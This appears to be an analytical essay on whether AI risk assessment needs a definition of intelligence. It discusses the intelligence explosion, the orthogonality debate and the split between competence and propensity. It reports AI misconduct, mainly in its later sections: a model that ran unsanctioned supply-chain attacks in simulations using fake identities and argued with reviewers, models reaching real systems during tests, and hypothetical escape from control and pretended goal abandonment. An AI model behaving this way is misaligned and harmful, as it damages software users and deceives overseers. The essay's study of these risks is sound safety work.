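Oldenburg and colleagues distinguish realists, who see intelligence as one universal capacity, from pluralists, who see many capacities, and describe how the two groups draw opposite conclusions from the same results. As developers made language models larger, scores rose on many tasks at once. In 2023, Bubeck and colleagues took GPT-4's wide range of abilities as a sign of early general intelligence. Melanie Mitchell had already warned in 2021 against treating each success as a first step towards general intelligence. She cited the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

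Realists and pluralists also disagree about what a model's failures mean. When a model can't plan far ahead, realists tend to see a missing part that engineers will add, while pluralists tend to see proof that the model works in a fundamentally different way from a person. Realists therefore lean towards rules that apply to any sufficiently capable model, and pluralists towards separate rules for each use, such as hiring or medicine.

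If this is correct, two honest assessors with the same test results could reach different conclusions about risk because they hold different views of intelligence. That is a more serious challenge to the weak competence claim than the complaint that nobody has defined "intelligence".

Oldenburg and colleagues use examples from published work, not a survey of researchers, to support the link between views of intelligence and concerns about risk. The link is also partly built into their categories, because one of the signs they use to tell realists from pluralists is which risks a researcher focuses on. They acknowledge that the boundary isn't clear-cut and that many researchers take both superintelligence and present-day harms seriously.

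Neither view of intelligence implies a particular view of risk. A pluralist who thinks that planning, hacking and persuasion have nothing in common still has reason to fear a system that is excellent at all three. A realist who believes in universal intelligence may think that machines are centuries away from having much of it.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how widely the gains from training will spread. Realists expect training that improves one competence to improve many others, while pluralists expect the gains to stay closer to what the developers trained for. Both can write down their predictions before the next model comes out. The rest of the disagreement is about which harms deserve attention first, which no definition of intelligence would settle.

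Oldenburg and colleagues also point out that if intelligence is whatever lets a creature cope with its surroundings, as pluralists tend to think, then every species that has survived is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that other properties would then be more useful to study, including how dangerous a system is to others. A pluralist therefore has a particularly good reason to assess danger directly. Still, people tend to look for what they expect to find, so a team that includes both realists and pluralists will probably test for more things.

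### The intelligence explosion

An argument the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965 seems to need a single scale of intelligence. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the original machine "the last invention that man need ever make" and the result an intelligence explosion.

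Chalmers sets the argument out in three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is, AI more intelligent than any person will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any person, superintelligence will follow soon after. Chalmers means AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

It follows that there will be superintelligence. He allows centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others. He adds the condition that nothing, such as a war or a decision by people to stop, prevents the machines from using their abilities.

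He supports the first premise by arguing that people could eventually simulate a human brain, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. For the second, he points out that engineers can usually improve a method once it works. The third depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

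Chalmers admits that the argument assumes intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. Otherwise "more intelligent than any person" means nothing. Even with a measure of intelligence, the argument depends on the scale. If it works for one measure, it will fail for some other measure that puts the same systems in the same order but spaces them differently.

#### The argument without the word

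Chalmers therefore restates the argument using two capacities, G and H, instead of intelligence. G might be programming ability, and H can be any ability people care about, such as doing science or making weapons.

G has to be self-amplifying, which means that people can create a system with more G than they have, and that among the systems that follow, any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the G of the best system they could create. Suppose people have a G of 100 and can build a system with 110. That system has 1.1 times as much G as people, so it can build one with at least 1.1 times 110, or 121. If each system builds the best successor it can, G grows by at least 10% a generation and is more than a hundred times its starting level after 49 generations.

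H only has to be connected to G closely enough that a sufficient increase in G will bring H to any given level. It doesn't have to be self-amplifying. Chalmers points out that the argument needs even less than this. A great programmer who is bad at chemistry may still be able to build a machine that is good at it.

Someone who thinks "intelligence" is hopelessly vague can accept every step of the restatement, so the intelligence explosion argument doesn't support the definition-first view. Chalmers makes a related point in his reply to critics of the original paper, some of whom thought that real intelligence requires understanding. He answered that they could replace "intelligence" with "understanding" throughout and the argument would still work.

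But the restated argument needs evidence that a particular capacity is self-amplifying and that it is connected to the capacities people fear. Chalmers calls the second point a substantive open question. The benchmark correlations are some evidence for a connection, but they come from a few years of language models built in similar ways, so they are a weak guide to what would happen after dozens of generations of machines designing machines.

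#### Objections about growth

The philosopher Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. Thorstad's objections are about how fast it would grow afterwards:

- An explosion that makes machines many times more intelligent than people is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinarily good evidence.
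- Good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation). In the 2000s they approved fewer than one.
- One slow step can hold up a whole process. If a tenth of a program's running time goes on a step that nobody can speed up, the program can never run more than ten times faster.
- Physical limits get in the way. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
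- Exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady, linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and similar tasks.

The point about ideas weakens Chalmers's argument the most. If the 10% gain shrinks to 5% in the next generation, then to 2.5%, and keeps halving, G levels off at about 121 and there is no explosion. Chalmers considers this the most serious obstacle of its kind, but thinks that small gains in ability are more likely to lead to large breakthroughs. His evidence is that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at designing things than an average person, yet designed a computer while most people designed nothing important.

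Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of a field, when easy discoveries remain, is weak evidence about later growth. He also objects that the argument switches from intelligence to skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still couldn't have designed a computer. Restating the argument in terms of design ability avoids the switch but creates another problem, since Turing's machines couldn't design anything. Thorstad is right on both counts, and the proportionality thesis needs better evidence than this example.

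The objection about linear gains is weaker, because it depends on the scale. In chess, each extra 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a similar complaint about every measure of AI capability: a small step in a benchmark score may be a large gain in ability, or the reverse. So critics who ask for a definition are right that claims that intelligence will double every year, or grow only slowly, have no clear meaning until someone says what the units are.

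An assessor can avoid this by using quantities that already have units, such as the hours of computing time a system needs to reach a given result. Slower growth could also matter a great deal. Chalmers notes that even if intelligence rises only a little, a large increase in speed could have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

#### Forecasting competence at AI research

Skill at AI research is the competence most likely to amplify itself, and people can forecast it directly. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the best public models would go from 27 hours in November 2026 to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, a year later. People can check whether this happens without agreeing on what intelligence is.

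The forecast still depends on which measure people extrapolate. If both trends in TasteVal, the test of research judgment, continued for a year, the best model's advantage over human experts in computing time would grow from 2.3 times to about 37 times, but the quality of the final results would become only about 1.8 times as high.

Neither trend shows that the improvement is causing further improvement. Companies have meanwhile been spending more on researchers and computing power, which can hide a fall in what each researcher achieves. Thorstad describes this happening with computer chips. From 1971 to 2014, chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, while their research productivity fell to an eighteenth of what it had been.

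A company could test for self-amplification by giving matched teams different generations of its models and the same computing budget, then measuring how much each team improved the next model. Gains that kept pace with the models' own improvement would support Chalmers's premise, while gains that shrank from one generation to the next would support Thorstad. The company would need results from several generations to tell the difference, and if Chalmers is right, each generation could arrive sooner than the last.

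## Whether the case for loss of control uses two meanings of intelligence

An intelligence explosion would produce very capable machines, but people would lose control of them only if the machines had goals that people wanted to stop them from pursuing. Those who expect a loss of control usually rely on the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states it as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else.

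Bostrom's examples include a machine that is far cleverer than any person but has the sole goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or of making as many paperclips as possible. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a clever machine with an urgent goal of becoming stupid might not stay clever for long. Russell gives a more everyday example in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. A self-driving car that becomes a better driver doesn't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

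### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument like this:

1. People may realistically build superintelligent AI, and it would be out of their control.
2. A system with any level of intelligence can have any goal.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI is an existential risk.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but they object that the word "intelligence" changes its meaning between them, not that nobody has defined it. The argument "Nothing light is dark; feathers are light; so no feather is dark" has the same flaw. Each premise is true in its own sense of "light", but the conclusion is false because crows have black feathers.

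According to Müller and Cannon, premise 1 is about general intelligence, because a superintelligent system must far exceed people in virtually all areas. Premise 2 is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding effective means to whatever goal a system has. Bostrom says this is roughly what he means by "intelligence" when he states the orthogonality thesis.

Someone could answer that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon reply that premise 2 would then hold for only some of a superintelligent system's abilities, and that the others might affect its goals. They therefore try using "intelligence" in one sense throughout the argument.

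If both premises are about general intelligence, premise 2 becomes doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Someone raised to care only about counting sand could come to think that a waste of a life. A system that far exceeds people in virtually all areas should be able to do the same.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, premise 1 becomes doubtful. Programs such as AlphaZero are far better than people at chess and Go, but they threaten nobody, because they deal only with the board. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that realises it could win more games with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity. Müller and Cannon point out that this computer would have to widen its "frame", its view of what is relevant to the problem. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, with a general,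 who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. A machine that could overpower humanity would have to think like the general, but then it should also be able to judge whether winning at chess is a worthwhile goal.

Müller and Cannon make the same point with an imaginary, much improved Go program. In the usual story, the program can work out that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, but it never works out that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to assume that the program can have the first two thoughts but not the third. They conclude that there is no sound argument yet for existential risk from superintelligent AI, though they admit they may have missed something. They also think that highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

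### Häggström's reply

Müller and Cannon mention four ways to defend premise 2, and reject all of them because people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, considers the four in turn:

- The system can't reflect on its goals. Häggström rejects this, because a superintelligent system can by definition do whatever people can.
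- It can reflect on its goals but doesn't. Häggström expects it to think about its instrumental goals all the time, since that is how it would find good means. How often it would think about its final goal is an open question.
- It reflects on its final goal but never changes it. Häggström thinks this is nearly right.
- It changes its goal but doesn't act on the new one. He rejects this too, because a system's goal is whatever it acts to achieve.

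He thinks a system would rarely change its final goal because it would have to judge any new goal by the one it already has. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips considers preserving ecosystems instead. It would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and keeping its present goal would nearly always lead to more. Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, compares the machine to a football player who wants the team to win and so has a reason not to become someone who might join the other side.

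A machine may sometimes have reason to change its final goal. Häggström imagines that a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maker and can read its code. The captor promises to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds otherwise. The paperclip maker then changes its goal for the sake of paperclips. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) use cases like this to argue against a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, on which almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence in every environment. The cases don't refute a weaker version, on which each combination is possible in some environment.

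The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems really are more important than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that changed its goal for this reason would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer is too easy, because anyone could explain away any change of goal this way. Häggström later admits that it is a bit circular, since it assumes that a superintelligent machine can have a stable final goal.

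So his argument works for a system that judges everything by one clear final goal. People aren't like that. Häggström thinks we change our goals partly because we don't know what we ultimately want, if we have final goals at all. An AI system's goals might be equally unclear, depending on how people build it.

His answer about the Go program depends on the difference between considering a thought and concluding that it is true. The program could consider everything on Müller and Cannon's list and reject some of it as false, just as it would reject the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. One thought on the list is that killing all humans has negative utility. If "negative utility" means winning fewer games of Go, this is false as long as the killing doesn't change the number of wins.

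Müller and Cannon didn't mean that by "negative utility", but Häggström has a better answer for other meanings. The program could correctly conclude that killing everyone would leave the world with less pleasure and more suffering, and go ahead anyway because its goals concern only Go. He therefore sees no need for two kinds of intelligence. Even skill at ethics can be instrumental, since a machine that knows what people think is right will be better at predicting and persuading them. This shows that ethical skill can serve a bad goal, but not that a machine could acquire the skill without its goal changing.

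### If there are moral truths

Häggström accepts that his argument could fail if moral realism is true, meaning that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. For the argument to fail, any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to discover the moral truths, and knowing them would have to make it act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it is true, the paperclip maker will probably abandon its goal of making paperclips.

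He doubts that it is true but can't rule it out, so he thinks it makes catastrophe less likely but still possible. Even if it is true, it might not protect people. If morality requires as much pleasure as possible, a moral machine might rearrange all the matter it could reach, including human bodies, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram.

Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that people who sincerely judge that they ought to do something will be somewhat motivated to do it. Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so fewer specialists probably hold both views.

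Dung also argues that internalism would give us little protection. Internalists know that someone could write excellent papers on ethics and not care about behaving well, but they say that this person isn't making sincere moral judgments. They could say the same about a machine that declared that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. This kind of internalism only limits what counts as a moral judgment, so a machine could still behave this way.

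Dung's reply is effective against internalism as a claim about the meaning of "moral judgment". It doesn't rule out that systems that learn to understand people well do in fact tend to learn to care about them too. Melanie Mitchell believes something close to this.

### Knowing what people want and acting on it

Mitchell and Stuart Russell disagreed about this in print before their debate, which was announced in February 2021 (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*, 2021). In 2019 Russell asked what would happen if a superintelligent climate-control system, told to return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level, decided to do it by getting rid of people. Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, replied that nothing could be generally intelligent without common sense, values and social judgment, and that these would restrain a machine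 in pursuing its objectives. She thought, though she said she couldn't prove it, that a machine's goals would develop with the rest of its intelligence through living in human society, and that nobody could simply insert them.

In the debate, according to the Computing Community Consortium, Russell compared AI to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and turned his food and family to gold. Mitchell answered that superintelligence was far away and that people should worry about surveillance and biased or untrustworthy systems. AI has since advanced much faster than she expected, so her argument about values now matters more than her argument about timing.

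Russell had already answered a similar argument from Rodney Brooks, who thought a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the problems it was causing people. Russell replied that the machine may well be aware of those problems, but that if they don't count in its objective, they are "none of its concern".

A confidence trickster knows that the victim wants to keep their savings, and uses this knowledge to take them. Understanding people better would make the trickster more dangerous. Mitchell may be right that a highly capable machine would have common sense, but it doesn't follow that the machine would have good values. Her argument works better for accidents, because a machine that understood what people meant by "reduce carbon dioxide" would be less likely to harm them through a misunderstanding.

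Today's language models support part of Mitchell's view. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that these models train on vast amounts of human writing and so have to learn concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early. They are therefore unlike the brilliant machine with no common sense that she found implausible. But the post adds that a model can understand these concepts without being motivated by them.

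Mitchell's claim that nobody can simply insert a machine's goals is only partly reassuring. If she is right, people are less likely to give a machine a disastrous goal by mistake, but they also can't just give it a good one. They would have to teach it good goals, much as parents raise a child, and that doesn't always work.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic, because evolved intelligence is never separate from values. What an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Even if something similar is true of machines, it shows only that they will have values, not that they will share ours. A cuckoo chick, for example, serves its own needs by pushing the other eggs out of the nest.

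### The argument without the word "intelligence"

Some defenders of the orthogonality thesis have been unhappy with the word too. *General purpose intelligence*, an essay defending the thesis, suggests that "efficiency" would be better because "intelligence" has too many connotations. But a system can be efficient at one thing or at nearly everything, so Müller and Cannon could raise the same objection again. It is safer to name the competences. A machine that escaped human control would probably need to be good at:

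- carrying out plans that take months, and recovering when a step fails
- predicting what people want and what they will do
- persuading and deceiving people
- breaking into computer networks
- getting money and computing power
- noticing things outside its assigned task that could affect its success, such as the fact that someone might switch it off.

The last item is what Müller and Cannon call widening the frame. It has to be on the list, because a machine without it would be no more dangerous than AlphaZero. The argument then becomes:

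1. People may realistically build a system with all the competences on the list, and it would be out of their control.
2. A system with all the competences on the list can have any final goal.
3. Therefore such a system is an existential risk.

Both premises now refer to the same list, so Müller and Cannon can no longer object that a word has changed its meaning. But the argument still has a gap, because Bostrom says his thesis is about which combinations are logically possible, and something can be logically possible but very unlikely, like a fair coin landing heads a thousand times in a row. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, criticizes people for defending the claim that a clever AI could have bad goals and then writing as if they had shown that this was likely.

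To close the gap, the premises have to include probabilities:

1. The probability that people will build a system with all the competences on the list is *a*.
2. If they do, the probability that it will have a final goal that is disastrous for people is *b*.
3. If it has such a goal, the probability that it will escape control and cause an existential catastrophe is *c*.

The probability of a catastrophe that happens this way is then *a* × *b* × *c*. If *a* were 50%, *b* 20% and *c* 10%, the probability would be 1%. These numbers are invented, but the argument is valid whatever the numbers are. Anyone who thinks the risk is negligible has to say which of them are small.

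Removing the word "intelligence" solves the logical problem that Müller and Cannon found, but it moves most of their doubts into *b* and *c*. That is still progress, because people can look for evidence about both without agreeing on what intelligence is. But *b* depends on a system's goals, which a list of competences doesn't include, and this counts against the strong competence claim.

#### Whether these competences are enough to escape control

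A machine might not have to be superintelligent to escape. Russell points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, even for sequences of digits, but survive only because people let them. A machine could similarly be worse than us at some things and still overpower us. Dung thinks that superiority in a few strategically important areas might be enough. If so, the argument would not depend on general intelligence.

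The comparison with chimpanzees leaves out that people build machines and can test them before releasing them, an advantage chimpanzees never had over humans. The size of *c* therefore depends partly on what people do with this advantage, and on the machine's propensity to use its competences against them.

Nobody can safely test whether the whole list is enough, but researchers can test the items separately. Müller and Cannon's doubts are mainly about the last item, and there is some evidence that narrow systems can already find unexpected ways to reach a goal. Dung mentions game-playing programs that learned to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing properly. But their strategies stayed within the game, so this is weak evidence that a system would find a strategy such as protecting its electricity supply. Researchers could find out more by giving a system a task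 in a simulated office and leaving a notice that someone plans to switch the system off before it finishes. If the system takes the notice into account without being prompted to, it has widened its frame.

#### Whether acquiring them changes a system's goals

To predict people well, a system has to know what they consider cruel and which promises they expect others to keep. It would therefore have many of the thoughts that Müller and Cannon's Go program supposedly can't have. That leaves open whether it would also come to care about what it had learned.

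Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton, who suspects that people's moral and other abilities develop together and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If the same is true of machines, those that become highly capable will usually acquire moral abilities too. Dung replies that moral ability isn't the same as moral motivation. He thinks that undermining the orthogonality thesis would require showing that a system needs certain goals before it can learn certain skills.

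That may be right about the thesis, but a critic of the risk argument does not have to show that much. Bad goals could be compatible with every competence on the list, while the training that produces those competences nearly always produces decent goals as well. The orthogonality thesis would then be true, and *b* would still be low.

Dung's evidence for the thesis comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding some results and not others. Systems can learn to score very well on almost any reward, including a pointless one. Harding and Sharadin point out that a little extra training often brings back harmful behaviour in a model that refuses harmful requests, which also suggests that behaviour can change while competence stays the same. But Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complicated real-world tasks from just any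 reward.

Researchers could investigate this by giving several generations of a model the same extra training towards a silly but harmless goal, such as mentioning sand as often as possible. They could then ask each model to reflect on whether the goal was worth having, and watch what it did afterwards. If Müller and Cannon are right, the more capable models should give it up more readily. If Häggström is right, models that really have the goal should keep it however capable they are. But a model with the goal might pretend to give it up to stop the researchers from training it again, so they would have to observe it when it had no reason to pretend, or look for the goal inside the model.

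Mitchell argues in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* that "we cannot even define the problem" without a better understanding of intelligence and of whether it can be separated from values. The restated argument defines the problem without using the word "intelligence". But she is right that estimating *b* takes more than measuring competence. It also requires a theory of how training gives a system its goals and whether those goals change as the system becomes more capable.

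## What risk depends on besides competence

A list of a machine's competences leaves out more than its goals. Even for an everyday harm such as theft, an assessor needs to know how often the system tries to steal, what it can access, what could stop it, and how much damage a theft would do. All of this counts against the strong competence claim, that measured competence is enough for a complete risk assessment.

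### A breakdown of risk

Suppose a company runs an AI agent on ten million office tasks a year. In one task out of 10,000, or 1,000 times a year, the agent tries to take money from an account it has no permission to use. Without safeguards, it succeeds 80% of the time, so the company should expect 800 thefts a year. If the bank checks unusual payments and the agent succeeds only 10% of the time, the company should expect 100.

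The losses depend on the agent's competence at taking the money, its propensity to try, its access to accounts, the bank's defences, and the size of the harm when an attempt succeeds. The table varies the first three one at a time. All the figures are invented.

| What changes | Attempts on accounts the agent can reach | Thefts without checks | Thefts with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 800 | 100 |
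| Propensity falls to one task in 100,000 | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| The agent can reach the account in only a tenth of its attempts | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| Competence rises to 90% without checks and 20% with them | 1,000 | 900 | 200 |

The agent is equally competent in the first three rows, yet the number of thefts ranges from 10 to 800. If the average theft costs £2,000, the yearly loss ranges from £20,000 to £1.6 million. The last row shows that greater competence can matter most where there are defences. The better agent steals an eighth more often when nobody checks, but twice as often when the bank does. An assessor who tested both agents only without the checks would miss most of the difference between them.

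Someone defending the strong claim could correctly answer that the 10% success rate also measures competence, under conditions that include the bank's checks. But the assessor still has to find out whether the bank carries out those checks, and can't do that by testing the agent.

Multiplying an agent's propensity to steal by its success rate can underestimate the risk. If testers order the agent to steal at random moments, they may measure a 10% success rate, but an agent that waits for a careless clerk will succeed more often. Low propensities are hard to detect. If the agent attempts a theft once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of containing no attempt. Testers would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing one. Competence is often easier to measure, because testers can tell the agent to try.

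The risk of misuse also depends on how many people ask a model for help and how often it agrees. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These figures probably overstate the protection, because a determined person can reword a request and try again.

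### Breaking into a hardened network

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published the results of its hardest hacking test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how the two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without human help. AISI had left a weak route for models to find in earlier tests of this kind, but it left none in this one. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the network and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed its design.

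GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, but typically needed 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI first reported a model completing its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network as recently as April. The Astra models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen models do in these simulations before.

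This is very good evidence of competence, although 12 runs on one network can't establish a precise success rate. A model with a true rate of 78% would still succeed 12 times in a row about one time in 20. The most popular comparison, between the 5 hours 18 minutes of the quickest run and the five months AISI spent building the network, is much weaker evidence. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that it compares the time taken to pass a test with the time taken to build one.

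To turn the result into a forecast of harm, an assessor would have to allow for several differences between the test and a real attack:

| | In the test | In a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | Testers asked for the attack, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off | Someone has to want the attack, and the public model may refuse to help |
| Access | A setup error gave the models extra access to internal systems, though no login details | The attacker often starts outside the network |
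| Defences | Automated controls, but no security team watching | Some companies have a team watching, while others lack even good automated controls |
| Size of harm | None, because the network was a simulation | Depends on what the network runs and what the attacker does there |

Most of these conditions made the attack easier than a real one, but some may have made it harder. Thesis9 notes that the network was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. The models therefore had less to search, but they also had fewer ways in and no employees to trick. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than the test revealed.

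The test also had no active defenders, so it provides no evidence about whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access once a security team noticed them. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that testers add such defenders. RAND also saw one AI model save time and money by building on another model's earlier break-in. A company that only partly repairs the damage from one attack may therefore make the next one easier, even if the models get no better.

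Real attacks followed a different pattern from the test scores. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In November, the NCSC said it had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency largely blamed widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to other models.

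Someone who ranked models only by their hacking scores would have looked for the danger in the wrong place that autumn, because attackers with cheap models and badly defended targets didn't need the best model. Competence still mattered, since the cheap models had to be good enough to use. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) also reasonably warns that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". A large rise in competence is a reason to expect more risk when defences stay the same, even if nobody can say how much more.

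### Power and how systems get it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that the property to study is power, not intelligence. By power they mean "the ability to modify one's environment". Intelligence alone would have been a poor guide to what humans would do to the planet. People today have much the same brains as people in the distant past, but better tools and more knowledge let them dam rivers and change the climate.

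People can also limit a machine's power without making it less intelligent. For example, a company can let an agent prepare payments but not send them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that organisations will generally trust a system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. They therefore put more weight on controlling how people use AI than on limiting what models can do.

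Defining intelligence as success at achieving goals makes it hard to distinguish from power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes giving someone a definition of this kind, close to Legg and Hutter's. The other person asked whether Donald Trump would then be the most intelligent person alive, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel's subtitle puts Stalin first. Stalin achieved many of his goals because millions of people carried out his orders, so his success is little evidence of how well he would have done without them. Testers can make the same mistake with AI if they credit a model with results that came from its tools. They can avoid it by stating what resources the model had and giving the same ones to whatever they compare it with.

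The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a competent system can use its competence to gain power. In Zero Energy, the models started without login details and still took over the network, though nobody gave them permission to go further in. Similarly, a persuasive system might talk an employee into giving it a password, and one good at trading could buy more computing power. Gradual trust also has a weakness, because a system that behaves well only while the stakes are low would pass every early stage.

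The reply is right that people don't always decide how much power a machine has. But the strong claim still fails, because how much power a system can gain depends on who is trying to stop it. In Zero Energy, the models had a head start and nobody was watching. With the same competence, they might have gained much less power against an alert security team.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment counts slightly against this, since the AI persuaded people to give up more of their bonus than professional canvassers did. But the bonus was only £1, and many people are happy to give to charity. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to a different part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. It accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but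 denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. It adds that their policy conclusions may be right anyway.

#### From ability to influence

Sienicki and Sienicki describe in more detail how a system's abilities come to affect the world. They represent its effective power as

P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η),

where c stands for cognitive capabilities, a for autonomy, r for resources, d for the authority people delegate to it, k for coordination with other systems and institutions, and η for its surroundings, including any controls. They don't say what the function F is, so nobody can calculate P. The formula is a checklist, and they warn that a system can be dangerous without having everything on it.

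Autonomy is a property of the whole system, including the software around the model. The same model can answer one question at a time or, with added software, keep planning and acting for days. Resources also change what a model can do, even when the model stays the same. A model that can only describe a bank transfer can make one once somebody connects it to a payment service.

Authority is different from access. An agent may have permission only to read a database but, because of an administrator's mistake, also be able to delete it. Another agent may have no authority but advise a manager who approves whatever it recommends. Sienicki and Sienicki think human approval gives little protection unless the reviewer has the time, knowledge and practical ability to refuse.

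Coordination can be unintentional. If a thousand hospitals use the same model to order medicine, one error in the model could cause the same shortage at all of them. The theft example doesn't cover this kind of harm, because it is based on counting attempts and nobody attempts anything here. It also leaves out a gradual loss of human influence, in which people hand over one decision after another until they no longer know how to take back control of them.

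In both cases, switching off the machine may come too late or do too much harm. The hospitals would still have the wrong stock and might have nobody left who could order by hand. So an assessor should also ask how much people depend on a system. People are more likely to rely on a system that works well, but its competence is only a rough guide to how much they depend on it.

### How often a model oversteps its task

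According to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during tests of their security skills over the summer of 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes an attempt to measure how often a new model would behave similarly. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. AISI told GPT-6 Astra only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, and used other language models to simulate everything it interacted with so it couldn't do real damage.

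Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, describes a typical attack. The model chose a software project unrelated to its task, wrote malicious code for it, and invented people to submit the code for review. Sometimes it submitted harmless improvements first, posted supportive comments under other false names, or argued against reviewers who had correctly spotted the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol completed an attack in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 completed none in a smaller set of tests.

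AISI then told GPT-6 Astra more plainly that anything not on a list was out of bounds. In the ten scenarios most likely to lead to an attack, the number of full attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs (52%) to 4 in 49 (8%). A few extra words of instruction caused this drop without changing the model's competence, which is strong evidence that an assessor needs to measure propensity separately from competence.

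AISI designed the scenarios behind the 29.2% figure to resemble earlier incidents and switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity, so the figure doesn't show how often the model would attack someone in ordinary tasks. The model may also have acted differently because it noticed that it was in a simulation. A count of completed attacks also mixes propensity with competence, because it leaves out failed attempts. The lower figure for GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore partly reflect less skill.

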